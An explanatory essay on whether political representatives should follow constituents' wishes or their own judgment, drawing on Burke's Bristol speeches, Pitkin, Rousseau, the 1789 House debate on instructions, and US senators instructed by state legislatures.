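# Trustees and Delegates: Whether Representatives Should Follow Their Constituents' Wishes or Their Own Judgment

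## What the dispute is about

Political representatives speak, vote and make agreements on behalf of others. Political theorists have long argued about what a representative should do when constituents want one thing and the representative thinks something else would be better for them. Some hold that the representative should act as a delegate and do what the constituents want, while others hold that the representative should act as a trustee and follow their own judgment of what is best. Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol is the usual reference for the trustee view. The argument comes up wherever one person acts for others, including in trade unions and on company boards, but most examples come from legislatures.

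Suppose a bill would close three small hospitals in a legislator's district and put the money into one larger hospital. The legislator has read the evidence and believes that more patients would survive as a result. Most people in the district oppose the bill because they like having a hospital nearby and doubt the survival figures, and they have said so in polls and letters. The party leaders have given no orders, so the legislator is free to vote either way.

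Real cases are seldom this clear, but some come close. Since the 1980s about 80 percent of the British public has supported letting a doctor help a person with a painful incurable disease to die, according to Bache in the journal *Parliamentary Affairs*. In 2015, 73 percent of members of Parliament (MPs) voted against an assisted dying bill in a free vote, in which parties let their members decide for themselves. This reverses the hospital case, because here the public wanted the bill and the legislators rejected it. A national poll does not show what each MP's district thought, but many of those MPs must have voted against what most of their voters wanted.

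### The terms

A representative is a person or body that speaks, votes or consents in the name of others. Those others are called the represented or, if the representative sits for a district, the constituents. It is not always obvious who they are. Dutch members of parliament, for example, have no districts, so when researchers asked them whose views they should follow, they asked about the party's voters (Andeweg and Thomassen 2005, *Modes of Political Representation*).

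Constituents' wishes are what they want, as expressed in votes, instructions, polls or statements. Their interest is what is good for them, whether or not they want it. In the hospital case the constituents wish to keep three hospitals, but their interest, if the legislator is right, lies in having one. The constituents think that keeping all three is good for them, so the legislator has to weigh their opinion about their interest against the legislator's own. Theorists also disagree about what interest means. The political theorist Brian Barry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, held that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases that person's opportunities to get what they want, which ties interest back to wishes. Political scientists have mostly avoided the problem by studying expressed preferences.

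A delegate does what constituents want, and a trustee does what they themselves judge best. *Institutions and Representational Roles in American State Legislatures* (Cooper and Richardson, 2006) describes the pure forms. A pure delegate sets personal opinion aside and votes as constituents think. A pure trustee looks for the best decision by some objective standard and, when the two conflict, gives constituents' opinion less weight than their own. Few legislators are purely one or the other. A politico acts as a trustee on some matters and a delegate on others, and might use their own judgment on a hospital bill because survival rates are a technical subject, but follow the district's wishes on shop opening hours. Citizens are also divided. A 2025 survey of eight European countries, reported in *Citizens' Preferences for Representation Styles* (Martini and Marzi, 2026), found 42 percent leaning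 towards the delegate and 43 percent towards the trustee.

Older writers use these words in different ways. Kenneth Janda noted in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (1968) that some had swapped "trustee" and "delegate" and that others preferred "agent" or "ambassador". Janda's own definition of a trustee covers both legislators who vote by their own sense of right and wrong and those who vote by their own assessment of the facts. The legislator in the hospital case is the second kind, with a factual belief about what will help the district. Many MPs who voted on assisted dying were probably closer to the first.

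An instruction is an order from the represented telling the representative how to act on a given matter. Authorization is the act or procedure that gives the representative the right to act for them, usually an election, though it can also be an appointment or a lottery. Hobbes (1651), in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, defined authority as the right to do an act, and said that a person acts "by authority" when whoever holds that right has given a commission or license. The legislator in the hospital case has authorization from the last election. The polls and letters express wishes, but nobody has issued an instruction. Authorization alone does not settle how the legislator should vote, because a delegate and a trustee can win office by the same procedure.

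### How a representative decides and whose good they serve

In the hospital case, the legislator thinks only about the district, but a legislator might instead think about the whole country. Political scientists distinguish the focus of representation, meaning whose good the representative should serve, from its style, meaning whether to follow constituents' wishes or the representative's own judgment. Eulau, Wahlke and colleagues (1959), in *The Role of the Representative*, used a distinction of this kind to sort interview answers from legislators in four American states.

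The two questions are logically independent, as Janda pointed out, but writers have often treated them as one. Burke is partly responsible, since he rejected binding instructions in the same speech in which he described Parliament as the assembly of a single nation. Martini and Marzi still describe the trustee as someone who serves the good of the whole nation, although they also cite critics who object to merging the two questions. Independent judgment does not require a national outlook, because a trustee can use it entirely for the benefit of one district.

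Doherty (2015), in *The Public's Concept of Representation*, crosses style with focus to get four kinds of representative. To tell them apart, suppose that most people nationwide favor the hospital bill, and that the legislator believes the money would save more lives if spent in a poorer region.

| | Follows wishes (delegate) | Follows own judgment (trustee) |
|---|---|---|
| **Serves the district** | Votes no, because most of the district opposes the bill | Votes yes, because the bill would help the district's patients |
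| **Serves the nation** | Votes yes, because most of the country favors the bill | Votes no, because the money would do more good elsewhere |

The two trustees vote against each other, and so do the two delegates, so the vote alone does not show which kind of representative cast it. A constituent who sees a "no" cannot tell whether the legislator obeyed the district or cared more about another one. In *Representation Rethought*, Rehfeld (2009) also distinguishes representatives by how sensitive they are to sanctions, such as losing the next election. Below, the focus is always the district, so that only the style varies.

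### From strict mandate to full independence

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the starting point for most later discussions, the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin called the argument about style the mandate-independence controversy. She described a range of positions that people have defended, from the most restrictive to the most permissive, and concluded that each side was partly right. These positions are views about a representative's duty, whether or not any law enforces it.

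The strictest mandate theorists hold that a representative truly represents constituents only when acting on their explicit instructions, and that any use of discretion falls short of the ideal. Polls and letters are not instructions, so on this view the legislator in the hospital case should ask the district for instructions, perhaps through a public meeting or a local ballot, and vote no if the answer matches the polls. If no instruction arrives in time, abstaining seems to be the only option, since a vote either way would require discretion.

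A more moderate view leaves the representative some discretion but requires consultation before anything new or controversial, after which the representative must do as the constituents wish or resign. Closing three hospitals is plainly controversial, so the legislator has to consult the district and then vote no or resign. Resigning spares the legislator from voting against their own judgment but leaves the district without a vote until someone else takes the seat. Alan Davey, a Stevenage resident with motor neurone disease, held his MP to something like this standard after the 2015 vote on assisted dying. The Comet's *MPs in Stevenage and North Herts give their views* reported his complaint that the MP "didn't bother to find out", though Davey did not claim that everyone in the town supported the bill.

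Other mandate theorists drop the duty to ask. Representatives may act as they think their constituents would want, but must obey any instruction they receive. With the polls so clear, the legislator votes no and need not call a meeting. But a legislator who is sure that people would change their minds after an hour with the survival figures could vote yes and claim to be following the wishes the district would have had. This seems to be a mandate view in name only, though the constituents can still stop it by issuing an instruction.

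On a view close to the independence end, representatives must do what they think best, except where campaign promises or an election platform bind them. The legislator therefore votes yes, against the polls, unless they promised during the campaign to keep the three hospitals open. In that case they vote no because of the promise. The promise would still count if the polls had since turned in favor of closing the hospitals, at least until the constituents released the legislator from it.

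On the strongest independence view, constituents have no right even to demand promises. Once elected, the representative must be completely free to use their own judgment, so the legislator votes yes whatever they said during the campaign. The position of Gill Furniss, an MP who opposed a later assisted dying bill, fits either of these independence views. In a statement to constituents, Furniss accepted that some of them would disagree and promised to keep listening, but wrote that "I must vote with my conscience".

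Over the whole range, the expected vote on the hospital bill changes only once, where the representative stops being answerable to constituents' wishes and becomes answerable at most to promises. The disagreements on either side of that point are smaller, though they matter in practice. Mandate theorists differ about what to do when constituents have not spoken. Defenders of independence differ about whether campaign promises can bind a representative in office. A politico moves along the range from one bill to the next.

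### Why the dispute matters for consent

A representative's vote can bind constituents who opposed it. If the hospital bill passes, the hospitals close for those who fought it as well as for those who wanted it. Rulers have long relied on this. When Edward I of England called a parliament in 1295 to meet the threat of a French invasion, his order to the sheriff of Northamptonshire required the county's two knights to bring "full and sufficient power" for themselves and their community, so that business would not stall for lack of it (*Three Summonses to the Parliament of 1295*, Internet History Sourcebooks Project). Hobbes wrote that a representative who makes an agreement by authority binds the represented as firmly as if they had made it themselves, but only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". Someone who thinks of representatives as delegates may say that the commission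 never covered a vote the constituents had plainly rejected, while someone who thinks of them as trustees will say that the election authorized it. On a middle view, the legislator wronged the constituents by ignoring them, but the vote still binds them.

A recent case from Minnesota shows how this looks to the people who are bound by a decision. On October 30, 2026, the Hermantown city council unanimously approved six measures that allow a Google data center to go ahead in a rural area near Duluth, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). Four days earlier, opponents had linked arms in the council chamber and chanted for two hours, until the council postponed the vote. The protest doesn't show whether most residents were against the project. The city has now agreed to it on behalf of its opponents too, and the project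 still faces three lawsuits.

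## Burke's case for the independent representative

On November 3, 1774, Edmund Burke thanked the voters of Bristol for electing him to the House of Commons and told them he would not take binding orders from them. He was by then the most distinguished speaker in the Commons, but he had never answered to a large electorate. Since 1765 he had sat for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and did as Verney wished. In 1774 Verney was short of money and could not offer Burke the seat again. Bristol was the country's second city and port. About 5,000 people could vote there, the third-largest electorate in the kingdom according to Underdown's *Bristol and Burke* (1961). Many of them depended on the colonial trade and followed politics closely.

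The quarrel over instructions began before Burke arrived in Bristol. The Independent Society, a radical club supported mostly by artisans, had tried to instruct the city's two sitting members to vote for parliamentary reform. When they did not, the club put up its own candidate, Henry Cruger, a New York merchant who ran the Bristol branch of his family's business. The radicals would not also endorse Burke, but some more moderate merchants nominated him on the second day of the poll, while he was still in Yorkshire. Voting lasted twenty-three days. Cruger came first with 3,565 votes, and Burke took the second seat with 2,707, only 251 more than the sitting member he beat.

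Cruger spoke first when the poll closed. He said he believed "that the electors have a right to instruct their members" and would feel bound by their directions. (A story that he said only "Ditto to Mr. Burke!" is false, according to Underdown.) Burke replied as if Cruger had said that the member's will ought to yield to the voters' will. Cruger had not quite claimed that, since a right to instruct could rest instead on the belief that Bristol's merchants and artisans judge Bristol's affairs better than any member can. Burke's restatement left out this possibility, which made Cruger easier to answer.

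### The argument of the speech

In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke began with what a member owes to constituents. A member should stay in the closest contact with them, give their wishes great weight and their opinions high respect, and attend constantly to their business. He should sacrifice his rest and pleasure to theirs and always put their interest before his own. The legislator in the hospital case would have to read the letters and take seriously the wish for a hospital nearby. A legislator who voted for the closures in return for a job with the construction firm would fail Burke's test as badly as Cruger's.

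Burke asked members of Parliament to put their constituents' interests before their own, but only to respect their constituents' opinions. He assumed that constituents' opinions can conflict with their interests, and that someone other than the constituents can tell when they do.

Burke gave two reasons why judgment is the one thing a member must not sacrifice to his constituents. The first is religious. Judgment and conscience are a trust from Providence, not from the voters, so the voters cannot take them away. The second is about service. A member owes constituents his judgment as well as his hard work, so "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". The religious reason requires a God who holds members to account, or at least a duty of conscience that no election can override. The reason about service requires that constituents be better off with the member's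 judgment than with his obedience. It also invites a reply that Burke did not consider. If a member owes voters his judgment, they could presumably release him from that obligation, much as a client can tell a lawyer to accept a poor settlement. The religious reason blocks this reply, but a reader who doesn't accept it needs some other ground for thinking that making laws differs from carrying out a client's wishes.

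Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail, but he held that lawmaking is a matter of reason and judgment. This assumes that the questions before Parliament have better and worse answers, whatever anyone wants. That is true of some questions, such as whether more patients would survive if one large hospital replaced several local ones. But how much extra risk people should accept to have a hospital close to their elderly relatives is much nearer to a matter of will, and there Burke's concession favors following the voters. Most bills raise both kinds of question, so his argument probably establishes less than he wanted.

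He then asked what sort of reason it could be "in which the determination precedes the discussion", so that one set of men deliberates while another decides, perhaps three hundred miles away from the arguments. Voters who settle their instructions in Bristol before a debate in Westminster cannot take account of anything that comes up in it. His argument assumes that members hear things in debate that constituents don't, and that they sometimes change their votes as a result. Distance matters less now that constituents can watch debates live, although most of them still miss late amendments. The second assumption is harder to defend, even for Burke's own Parliament. Lord North, the prime minister, usually had a majority of 100 to 150. By Underdown's account, Burke's speech of March 1775 proposing peace with the American colonies was fruitless, and for several months in 1776 and 1777 he and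 most of his allies stayed away whenever the House debated America. If most members make up their minds before a debate, Burke's objection to instructions applies to Parliament too.

Burke said that a member should rejoice to hear his constituents' opinions, but he objected to mandates that the member must blindly obey, and even argue for, against his own clear conviction. He said that such mandates were unknown to the law of the land. Some later constitutions expressly forbid them.

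In the best-known passage of the speech, Burke called Parliament the deliberative assembly of one nation, with one interest, that of the whole, rather than a "Congress of Ambassadors from different and hostile interests". Bristol chooses a member, but once chosen he is a member of Parliament, not "Member of Bristol". Burke argued that if the city has an interest or forms a hasty opinion evidently opposed to the good of everyone else, its member should be as unwilling as any other to promote it.

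The passage depends on the premise that the nation has a single interest and that members can find it by debating. If there is no balance of local gains and losses that all members could recognize as best, an assembly of bargaining advocates might do as well as one that reasons. Burke softened the premise soon afterwards, calling the nation's interests "various, multiform, and intricate" and saying that members must compare them and reconcile them "if possible". On this reading, honest debate aims at a single interest but may leave some conflicts unresolved. This is easier to believe, but it gives less support to the claim that Bristol loses nothing when its member stops acting as its advocate.

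Whose interests a representative should serve (the focus of representation) is a separate question from whether to follow constituents' wishes or personal judgment (its style). A member could therefore reject Burke's view that Parliament should serve the whole nation, rather than be a congress of ambassadors for separate interests, and still accept everything he said about judgment.

### Objective interests and virtual representation

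Burke's wider views help explain his confidence that a member can know constituents' interest better than they do. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, found no consistent doctrine of representation in his writings but identified two strands that bear on the speech. In one, Parliament is an elite that discovers and enacts what is best for the nation. Burke believed that every well-ordered society has a "natural aristocracy" fit to rule, and that the mass of people cannot govern themselves without guidance. On this view, elections are only a means of finding the right people, and Pitkin presumed that Burke would have accepted any other method that found them equally well.

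In the other strand, members represent interests, such as the mercantile, agricultural and professional interests. These are few, broad, fairly fixed and mostly economic, and each locality has just one. Pitkin called them "unattached" because Burke spoke of the agricultural interest as something real apart from any particular farmers. On this view, Bristol takes part in the trading interest without owning it, and its interest is an objective matter, like the depth of its harbor. An outsider who has studied it may know it better than the people who live there, and counting their opinions will not settle what it is. Brian Barry instead defined interest by people's opportunities to get what they want. On his definition, there is much less reason to think that a member could know Bristol's interest while disregarding its wishes.

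If members represent interests, a town can have a representative without electing one. Birmingham sent nobody to Parliament, but Bristol's members spoke for the trading interest, which Birmingham shared. Burke called this virtual representation. *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (Pârvu, 2010) quotes his definition from a 1792 letter to the Irish politician Sir Hercules Langrishe. Virtual representation requires a "communion of interests" and a sympathy of feelings and desires between a group and those who act in its name, although the group did not choose them. Burke thought this was often better than actual representation, because people may choose badly, whereas common interest and common feeling seldom mislead. The idea still has some relevance. According to the editorial notes to the letter at the online library Econlib, legislators in present-day democracies often serve people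 in other constituencies better than those people's own members do.

Burke put limits on virtual representation because his letter argued for gradually restoring the vote to Irish Catholics, who had lost it under an Act of 1728. He held that virtual representation could not last long without some basis in actual elections, and that Catholics had no tie of interest or feeling to the Protestants who sat in the Irish Parliament. They could not count on the landlords who had kept them out in the way that Birmingham's manufacturers could count on Bristol's merchants to look after trade. Pârvu finds it ironic that Burke played down the electoral bond when he addressed his own electors and insisted on it when he developed the idea of representation without election. The two positions fit together if elections matter chiefly as a guarantee of common interest, but Burke never worked this out systematically.

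### Burke's six years as member for Bristol

Burke took his constituents' business seriously. Early in the first session, six merchants asked him to change a law that put a heavy duty on Indian corn, and he got an amending Act through Parliament. In December 1775 he won changes to the bill banning trade with the rebellious colonies, to protect Bristol merchants. He later said he had often looked more like a ship-broker than a member of Parliament. One Quaker supporter warned him that such trifles won more applause than matters of greater consequence. Burke told another supporter that he hoped nobody would ever need to thank him for local services as distinct from his public conduct.

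Burke's first serious conflict with Bristol came in 1778, when he supported proposals to relax the restrictions on Irish trade. The Society of Merchant Venturers, which spoke for the city's leading merchants, believed that Irish competition in the colonial trade would ruin them. They held meetings, petitioned Parliament and wrote to every city and borough in the kingdom. Some of Burke's closest friends joined them. Burke replied in letters printed in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 02*. He argued that trade is not a fixed quantity, so Ireland could grow richer without making Bristol poorer, and that he would rather displease his constituents than injure them. He added that he would have been useless as an advocate for their side, because a member's influence depends on other members believing that he means what he says, and he had publicly supported freer trade many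 times.

Facing re-election in September 1780, Burke defended his record before a large meeting in Bristol. In *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol*, he answered four charges, the most mundane being that he rarely visited the city. He admitted that he had visited in only two of the six years since his election. He said that he came home tired after each session and that, during the American war, he could not bring himself to appear in a city whose enthusiasm for it he did not share. This was a weak defense for someone who had promised the closest contact with his constituents.

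Burke said that events had proved him right about Ireland. Parliament had made a few small concessions and rejected further ones under pressure from English towns. The Irish then raised 40,000 armed men, and Parliament hurriedly conceded far more than Burke had asked for. He told the voters that he had "maintained your interest, against your opinions", and that he looked to the opinions he and they "must have five years hence". This test is easier to apply than an appeal to unattached interests, since after five years the voters can say whether they agree. But the member has to vote before then, and their instructions cannot stop him. By contrast, mandate theorists who let members guess at constituents' wishes still let constituents correct the guess.

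Burke gave way a little in the debtors' case. The law let a creditor keep a debtor in prison indefinitely, and Burke backed a bill to let judges decide instead. Bristol petitioned against the bill. Burke disagreed with the petition but presented it with a strong recommendation, and he persuaded the bill's sponsor to postpone the bill to allow time to meet the city's objections. Riots in London then disrupted the House's business, and the bill was lost. Burke told the voters that he could not regret the delay enough if even one man had spent a year in prison because of it.

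Those riots were against a law that relieved Catholics of some old penalties. Burke supported the law, and some of his constituents thought Parliament should have consulted the people first. He answered that constituents have only one commission to give, and that "You could give us none to wrong or oppress". Hobbes had said that a representative's agreements bind the represented only as far as the commission goes. Burke limited the commission itself, arguing that voters cannot authorize a member to do what they have no right to do themselves. This seems the most durable of his arguments, because it does not require the member to know Bristol's interest better than its voters do, and it would hold even if persecuting Catholics were good for the city's trade. But it covers only votes that wrong somebody, and it would not help the legislator in the hospital case.

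The Guildhall meeting approved of Burke's conduct and urged him to stand. He did badly on the first day of the poll and withdrew on September 9. Lord Rockingham, the leader of his party, gave him a seat at Malton, another borough under a patron's control, and Burke stayed in Parliament until 1794.

The modern editor of Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* attributes his defeat in 1780 to discontent over the votes he had cast against his constituents' wishes. Underdown gives a fuller explanation, which I would summarize as bad organization. Burke had no effective election committee and had never tried to work with Cruger. The war had bankrupted several of his supporters and made opposition look unpatriotic. His stands on Ireland, debtors and Catholics "merely put the issue beyond doubt". Cruger's defeat supports Underdown's explanation. He had promised to follow instructions, but he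 lost heavily to two candidates who supported the government, partly because Burke's friends refused to vote for him. The election was therefore not a choice between a trustee and a delegate, since Bristol's voters were unwilling to re-elect either.

So the episode is evidence that voters can remove a trustee, but not that they will remove him for being one. Losing Bristol also hurt Burke less than defeat hurts most politicians, since a patron had another seat for him. The editor and Underdown both think he was right where he and the city disagreed, and few people now would side with the merchants on imprisonment for debt. But Burke was an unusually able member, and people remember him partly because later opinion came to agree with him, so his case is weak evidence of how often trustees are right.

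### Objections and replies

Burke's critics can ask who checks the trustee. A member who votes against the polls may be wise, lazy or corrupt, and the vote looks the same in each case, whereas constituents can compare a delegate's vote with their instructions. Burke's answer was that voters should examine a member's conduct as a whole, ask whether ambition, avarice or sloth had drawn him from his duty, and forgive honest errors. He also explained his reasons at length, in public, to people who could remove him. It may well be easier to judge whether someone is honest and hardworking than to judge a bill on Irish trade. But this check can catch a corrupt member and still miss an honest one who is wrong, and it is unclear why voters who misjudge their own interest should be good judges of character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin, whose own theory also included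 objective interests, never adequately specified how to identify them. That complaint applies at least as strongly to Burke. A trustee who can always say that voters have mistaken their interest needs some way to find out when he has mistaken it himself, and Burke's five-year test is the nearest he came to providing one.

Another objection is that local and national interests may really conflict. In the hospital case, the legislator might believe that the money would save more lives in a poorer region, and the district would still lose however long the legislators debated. Burke mostly denied that there was a conflict over Ireland. Where interests do conflict, his principle requires the member to side with the whole country. His best defense is that people without representatives lose when members act only as advocates for their districts. Ireland elected nobody to the British Parliament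 that restricted its trade, so an assembly of agents for English ports would have had no reason to consider Irish interests. A member can also put the local case fully and still vote on the merits, as Burke did when he presented the petition on the debtors' bill.

Voting for the general good works better if other members do the same. If Bristol's members do so while every other town's members vote for their own town's interests, Bristol makes its share of the concessions and gets nothing in return. Burke might answer that somebody has to begin, or that a member known to be fair wins more arguments, but Bristol's voters could reasonably want more assurance.

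Finally, fewer than one Briton in twenty could vote in the 1790s, and most boroughs had far fewer voters than Bristol, many of them only a handful. The ideas of a natural aristocracy and virtual representation suited the people who already held power. In *Public & Republic*, a study of representation in America, de Grazia describes virtual representation as the idea the ruling classes united behind when populists spoke up. Burke's own conduct gives this view some support. In his 1782 *Speech on a Motion made in the House of Commons*, on Econlib, he mocked reformers for claiming to have suddenly discovered that the admired English constitution was a fraud on the people.

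A Burkean can give up the idea of a natural aristocracy and keep the arguments about evidence, debate and justice, which do not depend on who has the vote. In one respect, the narrow electorate even counts against instructions. If Burke had obeyed Bristol in 1778, a few thousand freemen and freeholders, led by their merchants, would have been instructing him on a matter that affected the livelihoods of people in Ireland who had no vote in it. Widening the franchise weakens this objection, because more of the people affected by a law can then give instructions, but does not remove it, since a district's voters are always a minority of those who must live under the law.

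## The case for delegates and how binding instructions work

Henry Cruger told Bristol in 1774 that voters have a right to instruct their members, but others defended the idea more fully. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had argued in 1762 that deputies cannot make final decisions for the people who send them. In 1789 several members of the first United States Congress tried to add a right of instruction to the Constitution, and most of the American arguments for it appeared in that debate.

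### Why the represented should decide

The case for delegates begins with the claim that representatives use power that belongs to the people. In *Debate in House of Representatives*, the record of August 15, 1789, John Page of Virginia said that all power belonged to the people. He argued that every freeman would have a right to come and vote on the laws if the size of the country and the need for public order did not prevent it. Since they did, the people had agreed to let representatives exercise part of their authority. On this account, representatives exist because the voters cannot all attend. Most residents in the hospital case would have voted no if they had been in the chamber, and their absence is no reason for their representative to vote yes.

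Manin (1997), in *The principles of representative government*, contrasts acting through a messenger with acting through a banker. The messenger controls neither the content of the message nor its destination, while the banker chooses the investments and the customer controls only the return. Page's representative is much closer to the messenger.

Constituents also know things that representatives don't. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts told the House that people who stayed out of politics but watched it closely could offer knowledge that members were too busy with public life to acquire. In the hospital district, residents know which neighbors cannot drive and which road floods in winter.

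Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania argued that constituents whose representative may ignore them still have the next election, when they can remove a member who has gone against the general wish. But the next election will not reopen the hospitals. Voters also have only one choice with which to judge hundreds of votes, so a legislator who is good on everything else can defy the district on this bill with little risk of being voted out. Gerry thought that people who could not control their government during its term had given up their sovereignty. A later *Report on Democracy, Limitation of Mandates and Incompatibility of Political Functions* traces the delegate model to Thomas Paine, who wanted short terms and frequent elections as well as instructions.

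The strongest argument for delegates seems to be that a representative's power belongs to the constituents, because this argument holds even when they are wrong. An adult may refuse an operation that would help, and a friend who takes the refusal to the surgeon may not change it. The argument assumes that voters lend their power rather than hand it over for a term. Supporters of the trustee view deny this, and winning an election does not settle the question.

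### Rousseau on deputies

Rousseau went further than the defenders of instructions. In *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that a law declares the general will, which is roughly what the people as a body want for the common good. He had claimed in an earlier chapter that a people can transmit its power "but not the will". Someone else's will may agree with the people's on a particular point, but nothing ensures that it will keep agreeing. A deputy's will is therefore either the same as the people's or different from it.

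Rousseau concluded that the people's deputies are "merely its stewards" and can do nothing final, and that any law the people have not ratified in person is void. He wrote that the English thought themselves free but were free only while electing Parliament, and slaves afterwards. He allowed representation in the executive, because applying a law does not require a new act of will.

Rousseau's argument gives an ordinary delegate only limited support. Even if a legislator obeyed instructions perfectly, Rousseau would still want the people to ratify the hospital bill in a referendum. He also held that the general will belongs to the whole people, so one district's opposition would count as a particular will, which may conflict with it. He was more practical when he wrote about Poland in the early 1770s, because the country was too large for its citizens to assemble. He recommended that deputies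 follow exact instructions and account for their conduct to the local assemblies that had sent them.

Rousseau admitted that he did not see how a people could go on exercising its sovereignty unless the state was very small, and that Greek citizens had time to govern because slaves did their work. Emmanuel Sieyès, the leading theorist of the early French Revolution, drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. As Manin explains, Sieyès thought that people in commercial societies were too busy producing and trading to attend to public affairs, and should make government a special profession. A delegate theorist can reply that instructing a representative takes far less time than being one. A district about to lose its hospitals, for example, might need only an evening's meeting to agree on instructions.

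### How an instruction works

The fullest record of actual instructions comes from the United States. In *The Right of Instruction and Representation in American Legislatures, 1778 to 1900*, Squire (2021) collected more than 5,000 instructions and requests to state legislators and more than 6,600 from state legislatures to their members of Congress.

Only town meetings and mass meetings of voters could claim to instruct state legislators, according to *How Representation Worked*, Hall's review of Squire's book. When Brooklyn's city government tried to do so in 1857, a state representative answered that the inhabitants of the county were his constituents and that the aldermen were not his masters. Women without the vote could only petition, as someone pointed out at Ohio's constitutional convention of 1873–74. Charles Ingersoll, a congressman from Pennsylvania, called instruction the right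 of a majority and petition the right of a minority or a single person. Hall notes that Ingersoll was defending a rule that silenced antislavery petitions.

The meeting or legislature voted on a written resolution and sent it to the representative. A body that believed it had authority would "instruct" the representative, while one that did not, or that wanted to be polite, would "request" action. Some state legislatures instructed the senators they had chosen but only requested action from members of the House, whom the voters had elected.

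According to Hall, some representatives who disobeyed instructions faced no consequences, while others felt guilty, lost popularity, lost the next election or resigned. Many who accepted the doctrine thought that a representative who could not obey should resign. Some made an exception for instructions that would violate the Constitution, and Squire calls a representative who takes this position a conditional delegate. In *Cook v. Gralike* (2001), the Supreme Court observed that no early American instruction carried an express legal penalty for disobedience.

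An imperative mandate backs voters' instructions with a legal penalty, usually removal. Recall, in which voters remove an official before the term ends, is one way to enforce it, but the two differ. The Venice Commission's *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* (2019), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, explains that an imperative mandate binds a representative all the time. A recall begins only when enough voters ask for one. They may do so because the representative voted against instructions, but also because of a scandal or a tax rise that no instructions covered.

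Squire found that legislators obeyed instructions more often than historians had assumed. Hall reports that most instructions concerned economic development and that representatives nearly always followed them. This supports the delegate model less than it seems to, because legislators seldom disagree with constituents who want a road or a land grant. Instructions on contentious votes test whether representatives will give up their own judgment, but these were rare.

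### The debate of August 1789

While the House was working on the amendments that became the Bill of Rights, Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina moved to add the words "to instruct their Representatives" to the clause protecting speech, assembly and petition.

Much of the argument was about whether a right to instruct would include a right to be obeyed. Gerry said the words would bind nobody. He argued that representatives could still act as they pleased, voters could refuse to re-elect them, and the main effect would be to encourage people to send useful information. But he added that he thought the people did have a right to bind their representatives. George Clymer of Pennsylvania expected that members would have to obey once the Constitution recognized the right. Michael Jenifer Stone of Maryland thought that a law would be void if a majority of members had instructions against it,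 and that judges would then have to collect instructions from all over the country to find out what the law was.

James Madison argued that the amendment was either unnecessary or false. If it meant only that people could tell representatives what they wanted, the protections for speech, the press and petition already covered it. If it meant that representatives had to obey, he denied that any such right existed. A representative could not obey an instruction to violate the Constitution, and might know facts that constituents didn't, which made the measure they wanted dangerous. He also questioned what sort of right this was, since a disobedient vote would count like any other and the law would still bind everyone.

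Gerry accepted the point about the vote but denied that it disproved the right. He was correct, because an act can be wrong and still take effect. This does not settle whether an outsider who knew of the instruction could rely on the act.

Madison's better argument was that the whole people could change the Constitution, but the inhabitants of one district could not speak for the whole people and might contradict them. He thus accepted Gerry's premise that sovereignty belongs to the people but denied that a district has any of its own. Gerry had based his case on instructions that came from all constituents at once, which hardly ever happens. A defender of district instructions needs a different premise, such as that each district has a right to its own share of influence over a common decision. Page came close to this when he spoke of every freeman's right to vote on the laws.

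Other members had practical objections. Roger Sherman of Connecticut said that members guided by instructions would only have to lay those instructions on the table, an objection close to Burke's complaint about deciding before debating. Jeremiah Wadsworth, also of Connecticut, said he had known representatives who disobeyed instructions and won re-election, while those who obeyed against their own opinions "have ever after been despised for it". He offered no figures, and he was speaking against the motion.

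The motion failed by 41 votes to 10, according to Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*. Shortly before the vote, Aedanus Burke of South Carolina pointed out that the constitutions of Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and North Carolina already recognized a right to instruct. The vote is good evidence that the House did not want binding instructions, but the margin probably exaggerates the opposition to instructions in general. Clymer spoke against the amendment but was happy for constituents to send instructions if they chose, and James Jackson of Georgia wanted to leave both sides to their own discretion. Madison also feared that doubtful additions would sink the whole set of amendments.

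### State legislatures and their senators

Until 1913, state legislatures chose US senators and were in effect their constituents. A legislature was a small, organized body that met regularly and could pass a resolution quickly, which made the office of senator better suited to instructions than any other in the United States.

According to Terranova's *The Constitutional Life of Legislative Instructions in America* (2009), the practice flourished for about a century, although it rested only on custom. Senators served six years while majorities in the state legislatures changed quickly, so a new majority could have a senator from the other party with years left to serve. It could then pass an instruction he was certain to find unacceptable. If he believed in the doctrine, he resigned, and the legislature chose a replacement it liked better. Terranova describes how Southern Democrats used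 instructions in the 1840s and 1850s to purge Whigs, their main opponents, from the Senate.

John Tyler of Virginia, later president, was an earlier case. In 1834 the Senate censured President Andrew Jackson for moving federal deposits out of the Bank of the United States, and Tyler voted for the censure. Democrats then won control of Virginia's legislature and instructed the state's senators to vote to expunge the censure from the Senate's journal. Tyler believed this would violate the constitutional requirement that the Senate keep a journal. But he had supported the right of instruction since his time as a state legislator, so he resigned rather than ignore the order, leaving the Senate on February 29, 1836.

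The entry *John Tyler* identifies Tyler's successor as William Cabell Rives, who had resigned from Virginia's other seat in 1834 because of an instruction from the legislature's previous majority. Benjamin Watkins Leigh, who held that other seat when Tyler resigned, also refused to expunge the censure but did not resign with him. Instructions could thus remove senators who respected them more easily than senators who did not. Other states also sent messages. The General Assembly of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1835* include a March 1836 resolution requesting that the state's members of Congress work against expunging. The Senate expunged the censure in January 1837.

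In 1858 Tennessee's two senators argued on the Senate floor about whether senators had to obey their state legislature's instructions (*Senate Debate on the Right of State Legislatures to Instruct U.S. Senators*, reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington). The legislature had instructed them to vote to admit Kansas as a slave state. Andrew Johnson, a Democrat, said that when the sovereign people expressed their will, their agent had to obey, although he conceded that nothing in the Constitution required it. John Bell, a former Whig, answered that sovereignty lay with the people of Tennessee, not their legislature. He promised to defer to opinions the legislature had formed with a full understanding of the consequences, but not to hasty ones. Johnson replied that the legislature had taken four years to form this opinion.

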